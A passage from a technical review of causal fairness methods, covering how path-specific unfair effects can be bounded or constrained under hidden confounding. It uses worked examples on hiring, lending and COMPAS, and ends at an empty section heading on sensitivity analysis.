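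If the proxies are only weakly related to U, the numerator and denominator are both close to zero and the estimate becomes unstable. Jung (2026), in *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding*, describes this as a general difficulty for methods that assign roles to the proxies, because they have to solve an ill-posed inverse problem, where small errors in the data can cause large errors in the answer. Methods that learn a latent variable from the proxies avoid this, but their estimates remain biased if the learned variable does not match the real confounder. Jung instead learns a short summary of the proxies and other covariates that makes the treatment groups comparable, and adjusts for that summary. This method estimates ordinary treatment effects rather than effects along chosen paths.

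*Proximal Path-Specific Inference* uses proxies for a hidden confounder to estimate effects along chosen paths. In its example about preterm birth, the hidden confounder may be exposure to violence and racism, which epidemiological studies do not record. The method still needs a cross-world assumption to hold among people with the same value of the hidden confounder. Proxies for a confounder also cannot identify the joint distribution of M(0) and M(1), so an effect that is unidentified because of a recanting witness remains unidentified.

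### Constraining a larger bundle of paths

If nobody can measure the confounder, the next option is to find an identified effect that covers the unfair path along with some others, and to limit that. Nabi and Shpitser use a graph with two mediators, which fits their construction firm. M is the number of children an applicant declares and W is the score on the strength test. M can now affect W, and a hidden cause affects both M and Y. Sex then reaches the hiring decision by four paths:

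- A → Y
- A → M → Y
- A → M → W → Y
- A → W → Y

Suppose that only the first is unfair. Its effect is not identified, because M and Y form a recanting district. This obstacle disappears if M and Y respond to the same value of A. So let both respond to the new value a, and let only the arrow from A to W keep the baseline value a′. The nested outcome is

Y(a, M(a), W(a′, M(a)))

Comparing it with Y(a′) gives the joint effect of every path except A → W → Y. Nabi and Shpitser's own description is inconsistent here. One sentence leaves out A → M → Y, and the formula they cite is for the effect along A → W → Y alone. The correct expression follows from the graph, among people with the same background variables c:

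1. People who have A = a show M(a) directly, so its distribution is p(m | a, c).
2. Among those with m children and test score w, the average outcome is E[Y | a, w, m, c]. The hidden cause may make people with m children unusual, but they are the very people for whom M(a) = m, so no correction is needed. Selecting on w does no harm either, because W shares no hidden cause with Y.
3. For the same reason, the distribution of the test score under a′ for someone with m children is p(w | a′, m, c). This step uses the cross-world assumption for W.

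Multiplying the pieces and summing gives

E[Y(a, M(a), W(a′, M(a)))] = Σ over m, w and c of E[Y | a, w, m, c] × p(w | a′, m, c) × p(m | a, c) × p(c)

The adjustment formula supplies E[Y(a′)], and the difference is the effect of the bundle.

A limit on the bundle constrains the direct effect only if the effects in it have the same sign. With men as the baseline, the effects describe what happens when an applicant's sex switches to female. Suppose the direct effect is −0.10, and the paths through M contribute +0.08 because women declare fewer children than men and the firm prefers applicants who declare none. The sum is −0.02, which passes a limit of 0.05 in either direction, although the firm's direct penalty on women is twice the limit. If the two effects were −0.10 and −0.08 instead, the sum of −0.18 would fail. When neither effect is positive, the direct effect cannot be larger in size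 than the sum.

An analyst cannot confirm the signs from the data, because the separate effects are not identified. The analyst has to argue for them, for example on the grounds that an employer who penalises women probably penalises mothers too. Separately measured effects need not add up, so the remainder of the bundle, measured after the direct arrow has switched, must have the same sign as the direct effect. The signs must also agree in the corrected model, because an algorithm that only has to bring the sum close to zero may add an advantage on one path and leave the penalty on another.

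Even when the signs agree, the method may remove too much. With a single mediator that shares a hidden cause with the outcome, the only identified bundle that contains the direct path is the total effect. In the earlier example where only men with certificates got jobs, the total effect is 0.5 whether the firm rewards certificates or relatives. If the firm was rewarding men's relatives, reducing the total effect to zero removes the discrimination. If the firm considered only the certificate, and that was a fair requirement, there was no discrimination to remove, but the same correction stops the firm from using the certificate in any way that favours men.

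### Cutting arrows

Zhang and colleagues define indirect discrimination through what they call redlining attributes, variables that a decision-maker has no good reason to use. The standard case is a lender who refuses loans by postcode. All paths from A to the decision that pass through a redlining attribute count as unfair. If a recanting witness prevents identification, they change the graph:

1. Among the variables that A affects directly, find each one that has both a path to the decision through a redlining attribute and a path that avoids them. These are the recanting witnesses.
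2. Check every variable with an arrow into the decision. If a route leads to it from a recanting witness through a redlining attribute, delete its arrow into the decision.
3. In the altered graph, compute the direct and indirect effects. Change the decision probabilities as little as possible until both effects are within a limit, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.05.
4. Generate a new dataset from the result and train predictors on it.

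They defend this on the practical grounds that the owners of the data may want to prevent discrimination "even though the discriminatory effect cannot be accurately measured". Nabi and Shpitser object that this amounts to "redefining success". They argue that if the original graph represents what we believe about the world, there is no reason to expect a repair inside a different graph to make anything fair in reality.

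A loan example shows how the two positions differ. Race affects income, income affects postcode, and both income and postcode affect the loan. Income is a fair criterion and postcode is not, so income is a recanting witness, and the procedure deletes the arrow from postcode to loan. Suppose 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants have a high income. Of people with a high income, 80% live in a favoured postcode, compared with 20% of the others. The lender has so far approved everyone with a high income or a favoured postcode, which comes to 68% of white applicants and 52% of Black applicants.

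To find the unfair effect for Black applicants, we keep their actual incomes but give them the postcodes they would have if they earned what they would have earned as white people. The effect is 0.6 times the share of people who would have a low income if Black and a high one if white. The data are consistent with any share from 20% to 60%, so the effect is between 0.12 and 0.36. The effect is zero in the altered graph because the arrow has been removed.

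The effect along the postcode path was not zero in the lender's past decisions. An auditor who deleted the arrow and reported no indirect discrimination would be wrong by at least 12 percentage points, so Nabi and Shpitser are right about this case. But suppose the lender adopts a new rule based on the altered graph, approving everyone with a high income and a random 20% of everyone else. This rule ignores postcodes, so the effect along the postcode path is zero, regardless of how people's incomes would have changed with their race. Deleting the arrow is now accurate because the lender controls whether its decisions depend on postcodes.

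Cutting the arrow removes one reason for unequal treatment, but the new rule still approves 68% of white applicants and 52% of Black applicants, as before. The whole gap now runs through income, which the analyst had classified as fair. The 20% approval rate for people with low incomes is left over from the old postcode rule.

Zhang, Wu and Wu proved a general version of the point in the lender's favour in a later journal article, *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal*. They showed that a decision rule that meets the limit in the cut graph also meets it in the original graph, even in the worst case that the data allow. The proof works because the rule ignores every variable whose arrow the procedure deleted. The proof assumes no hidden confounders, so it covers recanting witnesses but not hidden causes shared by a mediator and the outcome.

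The result partly answers the charge of redefining success, though the article does not present it that way. The article cites Nabi and Shpitser's list of options, adopts bounds, and calls the earlier approach "workable but crude". Cutting removes a variable's whole influence, including any part that would have been within the limit and any fair effects the variable carries. A rule based on bounds can stay at least as close to the original data as cutting does.

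Even when a repaired dataset meets the limit on the unfair effect, predictors trained on it may not. In the 2001 Dutch census, Zhang and colleagues found a direct effect of sex on occupation of 0.220 and reduced it to 0.049 in the modified data. Four standard classifiers trained on the modified data had direct effects between 0.059 and 0.103, all over the limit. Cutting did not cause this, since the effects were identified, but the same problem could arise when predictors are trained on a dataset produced by cutting.

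### Predicting from variables the attribute does not affect

The simplest way to achieve counterfactual fairness is to predict using only variables that the sensitive attribute A does not affect, which requires no estimate of any effect. Kusner and colleagues proved that such a predictor is counterfactually fair, because changing A does not change these variables or any function of them. The analyst has to know which variables come after A in the causal order, but needs no equations or cross-world assumptions. The predictor remains counterfactually fair even if there are hidden confounders or the recorded outcomes reflect discrimination.

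There may be no variables that the sensitive attribute leaves unaffected. Kusner and colleagues studied data on 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, and believed that race and sex influenced both college grades and admission test scores. That left no usable features, and a predictor without features gives everyone the same score. Even one mistake about the causal order also voids the fairness guarantee, for instance if the analyst wrongly treats an applicant's neighbourhood as unaffected by race.

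The guarantee also does not rule out discrimination based on the causes of a sensitive attribute. In the example of prior convictions, the sensitive attribute was the conviction, and the applicant's sex was one of its causes. A predictor that penalized women for their sex would be counterfactually fair with respect to convictions, since a conviction does not change anyone's sex. Similarly, when the sensitive attribute is an applicant's race, the method allows a predictor to use the race of the applicant's mother. Kusner and colleagues reply that the problem is the choice of sensitive attributes, and that if race is on the list, the mother's race should be too.

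In the path-specific version of counterfactual fairness, features that lie on no unfair path keep their recorded values when A changes, so a predictor may use them directly. At Berkeley, a predictor could use the applicant's choice of department if we regard that choice as free. This recovers some information, but the predictor still cannot directly use features such as the law students' grades, which Kusner and colleagues regard as unfairly influenced.

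### Postulating latent variables

Kusner and colleagues try to separate what the sensitive attribute contributes to a feature from what the person contributes, so that the feature can still be used. Suppose a test score is X = αA + βU, where A is the sensitive attribute and U is talent, and success is Y = γU + ηA, where ηA is discrimination. An ordinary regression of Y on X and A reproduces the discrimination, but an analyst who knows α can compute X − αA = βU and predict from that alone. More generally, Makhlouf and colleagues write that a complete causal model lets an analyst estimate the latent variables, and from them the counterfactual outcomes, even when the graph alone does not identify those outcomes.

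Kusner and colleagues built two such models for the law students. In the first, race, sex and a latent variable called knowledge influence college grades, test scores and first-year grades. Knowledge is normally distributed and independent of race and sex. The analyst infers each student's probable knowledge and predicts first-year grades from it. The second model makes the stronger assumption that errors are additive. College grades are the sum of a baseline, fixed amounts for race and sex, and an error term specific to the student. Test scores have the same form. The analyst regresses college grades and test scores separately on race and sex, then predicts first-year grades from the two residuals.

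| Predictor of first-year grades | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| All features except race and sex | 0.894 |
| Remainders from the additive model | 0.918 |
| Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair predictors are about 5% and 6% less accurate than the predictor in the first row. Kusner and colleagues did not report the error of a constant prediction, the only kind possible with the previous method here, so it is hard to judge how much useful information the latent variables recovered.

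Both models assume how a person would have performed as the other sex, which the data could not determine. Suppose a woman at the start-up performs one unit above the average for women. The additive model implies that as a man she would have been one unit above the average for men, so a predictor that uses the remainder gives her the same score either way. Under the alternative model, in which the error changes sign for men, she would have been one unit below the average for men. The same predictor would then give her a different score as a man, which makes it unfair to her.

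Some parts of these models are testable. With additive errors, the remainders must have the same distribution in every group, so if men's grades vary more than women's, the model is wrong. The start-up data would pass this test under either model. Kusner and colleagues say that structural equations are in general unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable, and that we should treat such models as provisional. Silvia Chiappa's later method for correcting individual features also relies on latent variables.

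A latent variable may also reflect something other than what its name suggests. Kusner and colleagues fitted another model to records of 38,609 men whom the New York police stopped in 2014. In it, race and a latent variable called criminality explain who was searched, frisked or arrested. Criminality is assumed to be independent of race, so predictions based on it count as fair. But if officers search people more readily in some districts, men stopped there will seem to have more criminality, because nothing else in the model can account for the difference. Kusner and colleagues present the model only as an illustration and do not claim a solid theoretical basis for it.

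## How tightly can data bound an unidentified unfair effect?

When several causal models fit the same data, each implies a value for the unfair effect. The smallest and largest of these values are the effect's bounds. Bounds can be enough to judge whether the effect is acceptable. For example, an auditor who tolerates an effect of up to 0.05 has an answer if both bounds are within that limit, or if both are above it. Whether the bounds settle the question depends mostly on which hidden common causes the causal graph allows. A larger sample makes the estimated bounds more precise but does not narrow the gap between the bounds themselves.

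### The bow graph in numbers

In a bow graph, a hidden common cause may link A and Y. Suppose half of job applicants have a clean record (A = 1) and half have a conviction (A = 0), and let Y = 1 for those who get the job. Of all applicants, 30% have a clean record and get the job (P(Y = 1, A = 1) = 0.3), and 20% have a conviction and get the job (P(Y = 1, A = 0) = 0.2).

If everyone had a clean record, the first 30% would still get the job. Nobody knows about the half with convictions. Perhaps none of them would get it, and perhaps all would, so P(Y(1) = 1) is between 0.3 and 0.8. By the same reasoning, P(Y(0) = 1) is between 0.2 and 0.7. The average effect of a clean record is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and at most 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In general,

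−P(Y = 0, A = 1) − P(Y = 1, A = 0) ≤ E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] ≤ P(Y = 1, A = 1) + P(Y = 0, A = 0)

The four probabilities add up to 1, so the interval always has width 1, half the width of the range from −1 to 1 that was possible without data. Each person has one unobserved potential outcome, which could be 0 or 1. The interval always contains zero, so these data alone can never show that an effect exists. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues, 2014) credits these bounds to Robins and the economist Charles Manski, who derived them independently.

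An extra assumption can tighten the bounds enough to rule out zero. Richardson and colleagues take a made-up study of 2,000 HIV patients, of whom 1,400 chose to take the drug AZT. Of those who took it, 500 died, as did 500 of those who didn't. The bounds on the drug's effect on the death rate are −0.7 and 0.3. If the patients who chose AZT were at least as ill as the others, so that they would have died at least as often under the same treatment, the upper bound drops to the observed difference in death rates, −0.48, and the drug must have saved lives.

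The corresponding assumption in hiring would be that, if everyone were given the same record, people whose actual records are clean would get jobs at least as often as people with convictions. This plausible assumption is false in Nabi and Shpitser's example, because most people with convictions were men and the employer preferred men. There, it would imply that a clean record lowers the chance of a job by at least 0.8 percentage points, when a clean record actually raises it by 9 points. The assumption-free bounds, −0.504 and 0.496, contain the true effect but are so wide that they are nearly useless.

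### Direct effects without the cross-world assumption

Suppose there are no hidden confounders, but the analyst rejects the cross-world assumption that M(0) and Y(1, m) are independent. For an outcome that is 0 or 1, the average of the nested outcome Y(1, M(0)) is still the sum over m of P(Y(1, m) = 1, M(0) = m). The data give the probability of each event but not how often the two occur together.

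Two events with probabilities p and q occur together with a probability of at most the smaller of p and q. They must also overlap by at least p + q − 1 if that is positive. Applying this to every value of the mediator gives

Σ over m of max{0, P(M = m | A = 0) + P(Y = 1 | A = 1, m) − 1} ≤ E[Y(1, M(0))] ≤ Σ over m of min{P(M = m | A = 0), P(Y = 1 | A = 1, m)}

Robins and Thomas Richardson derived these bounds for a mediator with two values. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (Miles, Kanki and colleagues, 2015) extended them to mediators and outcomes with any finite number of values.

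In the earlier hiring example, 40% of women held a trade certificate, and men got offers at a rate of 0.3 without one and 0.6 with one. The formula puts the nested average between 0 and 0.7. Subtracting women's actual offer rate of 0.32 puts the direct effect between −0.32 and 0.38. The mediation formula gave a single value, 0.10, only because it relies on the cross-world assumption.

The bounds are tighter when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Suppose the certificate comes in two grades:

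| | No certificate | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of women | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Men's offer rate | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Smallest overlap | 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Largest overlap | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The nested average is between 0.35 and 0.55. If women's overall offer rate is 0.30, the direct effect is between 0.05 and 0.25, so the firm favours men however the two worlds are related. The two bounds are equal if every woman has the same mediator value, or if men's certificates fully determine their outcomes.

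A recanting witness leads to a similar calculation. In the earlier example, a court allowed the firm to count work experience but not the certificate that helped people get it, and the unfair effect was 0 under one model and −0.3 under another. The only unknown is the share of people who would hold the certificate under either sex. Half of each sex holds it, so this share is between 0 and 0.5. The effect rises steadily with the share, so the two models give the bounds. If the witness has p values, the unknown joint distribution has (p − 1)² free numbers, and Miles and colleagues find the bounds with a linear programme, which minimises or maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear constraints.

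Their application shows how much the conclusion can depend on these assumptions. They studied 6,627 HIV patients in Nigeria, each taking one of two drug combinations, and asked whether one combination failed more often because of how reliably patients took it (adherence). Drug toxicity affects both adherence and treatment failure, which makes it a recanting witness. Ignoring toxicity gave a small but significant negative indirect effect. Assuming that toxicity and adherence do not interact gave a significant positive one. Without the cross-world assumption, the bounds were wide and included zero.

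### A hidden cause of the mediator and the outcome

If a hidden cause links M and Y, men's offer rate at a given m no longer equals P(Y(1, m) = 1), and the bounds above do not apply. Some people still provide information. If a person would have M = m under either sex, the nested outcome is simply the outcome as a man. At least P(Y = 1, M = m | A = 1) + P(M = m | A = 0) − 1 of the population must be of this kind and also get an offer as men. Counting the people who would be rejected as men gives an upper limit in the same way. For each m,

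P(Y = 1, M = m | A = 1) + P(M = m | A = 0) − 1 ≤ E[Y(1, M(0))] ≤ 2 − P(Y = 0, M = m | A = 1) − P(M = m | A = 0)

The average must also be between 0 and 1. For a mediator with two values, these limits are equivalent to bounds that Arvid Sjölander published in 2009 and that Richardson and colleagues reproduce. These bounds are sharp, meaning that no narrower bounds are valid without more assumptions.

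In the first hiring table, these limits don't narrow the possible range of the direct effect. It is between −0.32 and 0.68, the same range one gets by letting the nested average be any number from 0 to 1. The bounds are narrower in the earlier example where only men with certificates got jobs. There they are exactly 0, the direct effect if the firm rewarded certificates, and 0.5, the direct effect if it rewarded men for having relatives in the trade.

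The bounds can also exclude zero. Suppose 95% of women and 95% of men hold the certificate, and 90% of all men both hold it and get an offer. Then at least 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 85% of applicants would get an offer if the firm treated them as men but they had the certificate status they would have as women. If only half of the women actually get offers, the direct effect is at least 0.35, however strong the hidden confounding. The certificate can explain little of the gap in offers because nearly everyone in both groups holds it.

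Sjölander also derived bounds under three monotonicity assumptions: being a man never prevents anyone from getting a certificate, being a man never prevents anyone from getting an offer, and having a certificate never prevents anyone from getting an offer. In the first hiring table, these assumptions put the direct effect between 0 and 0.16, which is the total effect. The lower bound of 0 follows from the second assumption, so the bounds limit how large the discrimination against women can be but are not evidence that there is any.

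### How many people does the unfair path affect?

An average direct effect of 0.10 might mean that 10% of women lose an offer because of their sex, or that more than 10% do while other women gain one. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, define direct harm as the share of people whose outcome gets worse when the treatment switches along the direct path only. Their cross-world assumption identifies the average effects but not this share, because the share depends on two potential outcomes of the same person.

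The overlap argument bounds the unfair effect. In the hiring table, 32% of women got offers, and 42% would have if the firm had treated them as men. So at least 10% of women lost an offer because of the firm's response to their sex. At most 42% did, in which case every woman who got an offer would have been rejected if treated as a man. For outcomes with more than two values, Yan and colleagues use Makarov bounds, which compare the two outcome distributions at every threshold and keep the largest gap.

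Background variables can tighten such bounds. Suppose the firm's response to sex lowers younger women's chance of an offer by 20 percentage points and raises older women's by 20 points, and the two groups are equally large. The average effect is zero, so without data on age, the lower bound on the share of women affected is also zero. Computing the bounds within each age group shows that at least 10% of all women lose an offer and at least 10% gain one.

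A gain along one path can also offset a person's loss along another. In an example from Yan and colleagues, half the people lose through the direct path and recover through the mediator, and the reverse happens to the other half. Each path harms half the population, even though nobody is worse off in total.

Yan and colleagues applied the method to Moving to Opportunity, a US experiment that offered poor families housing vouchers, with neighbourhood poverty as the mediator and adults' psychological distress as the outcome. They estimate that the offer made between 32% and 46% of adults worse off by routes other than neighbourhood poverty. For the route through poverty, the bounds are 4% and 94%. They count any worsening, however slight, as harm. They treat harm to individuals as separate from fairness between groups, but an auditor could use the same bounds to assess how many people an unfair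 path could have affected.

### Bounds for one person's prediction

To check counterfactual fairness for a woman with background c and mediator value m, an auditor needs her chance of a favourable prediction had she been a man. In the w graph, this chance was a weighted average of the predictions for men with the same background, with unidentified weights. Whatever the weights are, the average stays within the range of those predictions. Wu, Zhang and Wu therefore bound it by the extremes:

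min over m′ of P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, c, m′) ≤ P(Ŷ(1) = 1 | A = 0, c, M = m) ≤ max over m′ of P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, c, m′)

Subtracting her actual chance, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, c, m), from the minimum and maximum gives the lower and upper bounds on the effect. The minimum and maximum range only over mediators in her profile.

To check the bounds, Wu, Zhang and Wu built a causal model with five binary variables and independent hidden causes, and drew 100,000 records from it. They knew the whole model, so they could compute the true effects.

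| Profile | Lower bound | True effect | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.328 | 0.399 |
| 2 | 0.177 | 0.467 | 0.471 |
| 3 | −0.082 | −0.038 | 0.147 |
| 4 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.374 |

All four true effects are within their bounds. With a tolerance of 0.05, an auditor could call the model unfair to people with profiles 1, 2 and 4. The true effect for profile 3 is within the tolerance, but the bounds are too wide to show it.

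These bounds are valid but not always as tight as they could be, because the closed form allows any weights and ignores how common each mediator value is among men. In the earlier program that accepts exactly the applicants with certificates, it gives bounds of 0 and 1 for a woman without a certificate, although the true lower bound is one third.

### Searching through all causal models

Wu and colleagues wanted bounds that use all the information in the data, for any combination of paths and any profile. Their method, PC-Fairness, adapts one that Alexander Balke and Pearl proposed in 1994. It searches every causal model that has the given graph and fits the data. This search is possible if every observed variable has finitely many values.

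The first step is to replace the hidden causes with response functions. Hidden causes may be numerous and complicated, but all that matters about them is how they make a variable respond to its direct causes. If Y and its only cause A both take the values 0 and 1, there are four possible responses:

| Type of applicant | Y(0) | Y(1) | Effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never gets the job | 0 | 0 | 0 |
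| Gets it only with A = 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Gets it only with A = 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Always gets it | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A is either 0 or 1, so a causal model for the bow graph amounts to 2 × 4 = 8 probabilities, one for each combination of an attribute value and a type.

Next, the data constrain these unknowns. An applicant with A = 1 who gets the job is of either the second or the fourth type, so the probabilities of those two types (for A = 1) must add up to P(Y = 1, A = 1) = 0.3. The other three kinds of record give similar equations.

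The objective is then the effect, which here is the total probability of the second type minus that of the third. For a path-specific effect, one evaluates the same response function for a recanting witness at each value of A and passes the two results along their respective paths. For a particular person, one counts only the combinations that would produce the person's profile and divides by the profile's known probability. The objective is still a weighted sum of the unknowns.

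Finally, a solver minimises and maximises the objective. In the bow example, the second type can account for at most 0.3 of the applicants with A = 1 and 0.3 of those with A = 0, which gives an upper bound of 0.6. The third type can account for at most 0.2 in each group, which gives a lower bound of −0.4. Both match the earlier bounds.

Other information can be added as further constraints. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) adds the result of each experiment as a constraint. Suppose an experiment with fictitious applications showed that 60% of all applicants would get the job with a clean record. Half of these, or 30% of all applicants, must be people with convictions. Only 20% of all applicants have a conviction and got the job anyway, so at least 10% must have been rejected because of their conviction. Rejected applicants with convictions make up 30%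 of the total, so between a third and all of them would have got the job with a clean record. Without the experiment, the range would be from none to all.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on two artificial datasets with four variables each, using a tolerance of 0.1. In one dataset, the hidden variables were independent and the true path-specific effect was 0.1793. Earlier bounds, from the journal article by Zhang, Wu and Wu, were −0.2605 and 0.2656, too wide to determine whether there was discrimination. The new bounds were 0.1772 and 0.1836, both above the tolerance, which clearly shows discrimination. The new method also settled two of four profiles that the closed-form bounds had left open. The interval for one shrank from [−0.4383, −0.0212] to [−0.0783, −0.0212], which is within the tolerance. The interval for the other shrank from [−0.1192, 0.2979] to [0.1282, 0.2847], which is entirely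 above it.

In the other dataset, a single hidden confounder affected all the variables:

| Profile | Lower bound | True effect | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4548 | 0.1507 | 0.5452 |
| 2 | −0.5565 | −0.0928 | 0.4435 |
| 3 | −0.5065 | 0.0561 | 0.4935 |
| 4 | −0.4598 | 0.0548 | 0.5402 |

Every interval has width 1 because the nested outcome can have any probability from 0 to 1, and the data contribute only the person's actual chance of a favourable decision. The intervals therefore cannot show whether the decision is fair or unfair for any profile. These bounds are the tightest possible, so narrowing them would require further assumptions, such as a limit on the strength of the confounding.

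On the Adult census data, the method narrowed the closed-form bounds for six of eight groups and changed the auditor's conclusion for one. With the new bounds, the auditor finds an unfair effect in four groups and none in one, and cannot decide about the other three. The intervals are far narrower than 1 because they rely on the assumption that hidden causes are independent. Fawkes and colleagues showed that this assumption and an unconfounded attribute cannot both hold for that dataset, so the true effects may be outside the bounds.

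### Does the programme stay linear?

The published programme lets the response functions of different variables depend on each other in any way, which amounts to allowing hidden confounding between any of the variables. It has no constraint requiring hidden causes to be independent, and without one it could not have produced an interval as narrow as 0.1772 to 0.1836. Adding that constraint would make the programme nonlinear, because the probability of a combination of response functions would have to equal the product of their separate probabilities, which are unknowns.

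The products sometimes disappear. Wu and colleagues note in their conclusion that only the variables that cause the identification problem need response functions, which for a recanting witness means the witness alone. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (Bellot, 2026) makes this precise. A variable's observed probabilities can replace its response functions if it has no hidden confounder and each event in the query involves it in only one world. The objective is linear if this leaves only one group of unknowns, but if an event depends on two groups that the data do not identify, their probabilities generally multiply.

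A small example shows how assuming independent hidden causes can tighten the bounds. Sex affects who holds a certificate, the certificate affects who gains experience, and a scoring program accepts exactly the people with experience. One woman has neither a certificate nor experience. Let u be the chance that she would have had a certificate as a man, and v the chance that a certificate would have given her experience. If 40% of women and 60% of men hold certificates, u is at least one third. If 80% of certificate holders and 20% of other people gain experience, v is at least three quarters. Under independent hidden causes, her chance of acceptance as a man is u × v, which is between 0.25 and 1. Without independence, the linear programme would give bounds of 0 and 1.

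By this criterion, bounding the path-specific effect in the artificial data with independent hidden variables is a linear problem. Bounding the effects for individual profiles in those data generally is not, because each profile contains two mediators, one of which affects the other. A linear programme is therefore guaranteed to give the tightest bounds only if the analyst allows arbitrary confounding, although Wu and colleagues claim that it does so in any situation.

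Bellot gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a single linear programme to be enough, covering graphs in which each group of confounded variables has at most two hidden causes. His software uses more general optimisation in other cases. According to *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026), a program called Autobounds handles the general case by dividing the space of models into ever smaller regions. Its bounds are guaranteed to be valid and get tighter as it runs, but such methods may fail to converge on complicated problems.

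Size is a problem even for linear programmes. A two-valued variable with k two-valued causes has 2 to the power 2^k response functions: 4 for one cause, 16 for two, 256 for three and 65,536 for four. Wu and colleagues call this growth exponential in the number of causes, but it is faster than that. If each variable may affect all later ones and anything may be confounded, the number of unknowns grows as follows:

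| Two-valued variables | Unknown probabilities |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 128 |
| 4 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 2,147,483,648 |

One remedy is to drop some constraints, as *The Causal Marginal Polytope for Bounding Treatment Effects* (2022) does. The resulting bounds are still valid but can be wider. Another is to group values together, which the method already requires for continuous variables such as income. In a review published alongside PC-Fairness (NeurIPS 2019), one reviewer called the method severely limited for this reason.

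### Sampling causal models instead

In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim draw causal models at random from those that fit the data, compute the effect in each, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This avoids listing all response functions.

Bounding the effect requires a limit on how many states each hidden variable can have. Rho and colleagues prove that d + 1 states are always enough, where d is the number of possible combinations of values of the observed variables in the hidden variable's confounded group and their direct causes. Any model whose hidden variables have more states can be replaced by one within this limit that has the same graph, data distribution and value of the chosen effect. With four two-valued variables, the limit is 2⁴ + 1 = 17 states. It rises to 33 with five and 65 with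 six.

The sampler starts with equally likely hidden states and random functions from states to observed values. It then repeats four steps:

1. Give each person in the data a hidden state, chosen at random from those that could have produced the person's record, with likelier states chosen more often.
2. Draw new random functions, and adjust them to match the records and the assigned states.
3. Count how many people are in each state, and draw new state probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, based on these counts and a small constant.
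4. Compute the effect in the resulting model.

Rho and colleagues discarded the first 2,000 rounds and kept the next 4,000. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the intervals contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects. A spurious effect is the part of a group difference that comes from common causes.

They then applied the method to COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. All variables had two values, and a score above 5 out of 10 counted as high. Defendants over 30 got high scores 20 percentage points less often than younger ones. The estimates of how much of this is a direct effect of age need careful reading, because they switch age in different directions:

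| Effect of age on getting a high score | Direction of the switch | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect, in the summary table | Defendants over 30 become under 30 | 0.033 to 0.451 |
| Direct effect, in the text | Under 30 to over 30 | −0.235 to 0.001 |
| Path-specific effect along the direct arrow | Under 30 to over 30 | −0.004 to 0.098 |
| Effect for those with over two prior offences, charged with a misdemeanour | Defendants under 30 become over 30 | 0.029 to 0.367 |
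| The same, charged with a felony | Defendants under 30 become over 30 | 0.012 to 0.254 |

In the first two rows, being older directly lowers the score. The interval in the third row is mostly positive for the same switch as in the second, and the two intervals barely overlap. They can both be right, because direct effects can differ between groups and the third row averages over everyone. The last two rows also include the effects through criminal history. The abstract's statement that growing older has a negative direct effect depends on which of these quantities one chooses.

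The direction of the effect of sex depends on the defendant's prior offences and charge. A woman with at most two prior offences and a misdemeanour charge would be 8 to 47 percentage points more likely to get a high score if she were a man. A woman with more than two prior offences and a felony charge would be 2 to 41 percentage points less likely to get one if she were a man.

The interval for race is the narrowest, with a spurious effect of 0.235 to 0.277. In the graph that Rho and colleagues inferred, race has no directed path to the score, so its direct and indirect effects are zero by construction. The spurious effect therefore equals the difference in the rate of high scores between African-American and other defendants, which is 0.254 in the data. This difference is identified, so the interval reflects only sampling and the randomness of the algorithm. The text describes the spurious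 effect as how much more likely a high score would become if a defendant had been African-American, but in this graph changing a defendant's race would not change the score.

### What does the 95% refer to?

Rho and colleagues describe their intervals as containing the effect for 95% of the models that can generate the data. There are infinitely many such models, so "95%" has no meaning until the analyst decides how much weight each gets. These weights are the prior, a distribution over models that the analyst chooses before seeing the data. Accordingly, their theorem about the sampler begins with "given priors".

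The prior's influence on the estimate of an identified effect fades as data accumulate, but its influence on the estimate of an unidentified effect never goes away. In the bow example, the average effect is 0.1 + 0.5 × (s − t), where s is the share of people with convictions who would get the job with a clean record, and t is the share of people with clean records who would get it with a conviction. Data on A and Y provide no information about s or t, however large the sample.

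With unlimited data, if the analyst considers every value of the shares s and t from 0 to 1 equally likely, the 95% interval for the effect is −0.29 to 0.49. If the analyst instead expects both shares to be near one half, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the interval is 0.03 to 0.17, and a clean record seems certain to help. The data are the same in both cases and allow any effect from −0.4 to 0.6.

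The sampler's prior consists of the Dirichlet constant, how it draws random functions, and the number of hidden states. Seventeen states suffice for the analysis of race, and Rho and colleagues used 20. The three extra states do not enlarge the set of possible effects, but they can change how often the sampler samples each part of it. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) trains a neural network on artificial examples drawn from a prior over causal models, to avoid solving a new problem for each dataset. The prior matters there too, because it determines which models appear often in training.

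Rho and colleagues suggest approximating the worst case with the smallest and largest sampled effects. This works if the sampler reaches the extremes, which may take very many draws. Under the second prior above, 4,000 draws would span only about −0.02 to 0.22.

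## How much hidden confounding would overturn a fairness verdict?

If an analyst assumes no hidden confounding, the estimate of the unfair effect is a single number. If the analyst allows any amount of confounding, the estimate is often an interval too wide to use. Sensitivity analysis covers the cases in between. The analyst limits the strength of the confounding with a parameter, computes bounds on the effect, then relaxes the limit and computes them again. The bounds start at the single number and widen towards the interval obtained with no limit. A verdict of discrimination holds until the interval includes an effect small enough to tolerate.

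### The marginal sensitivity model

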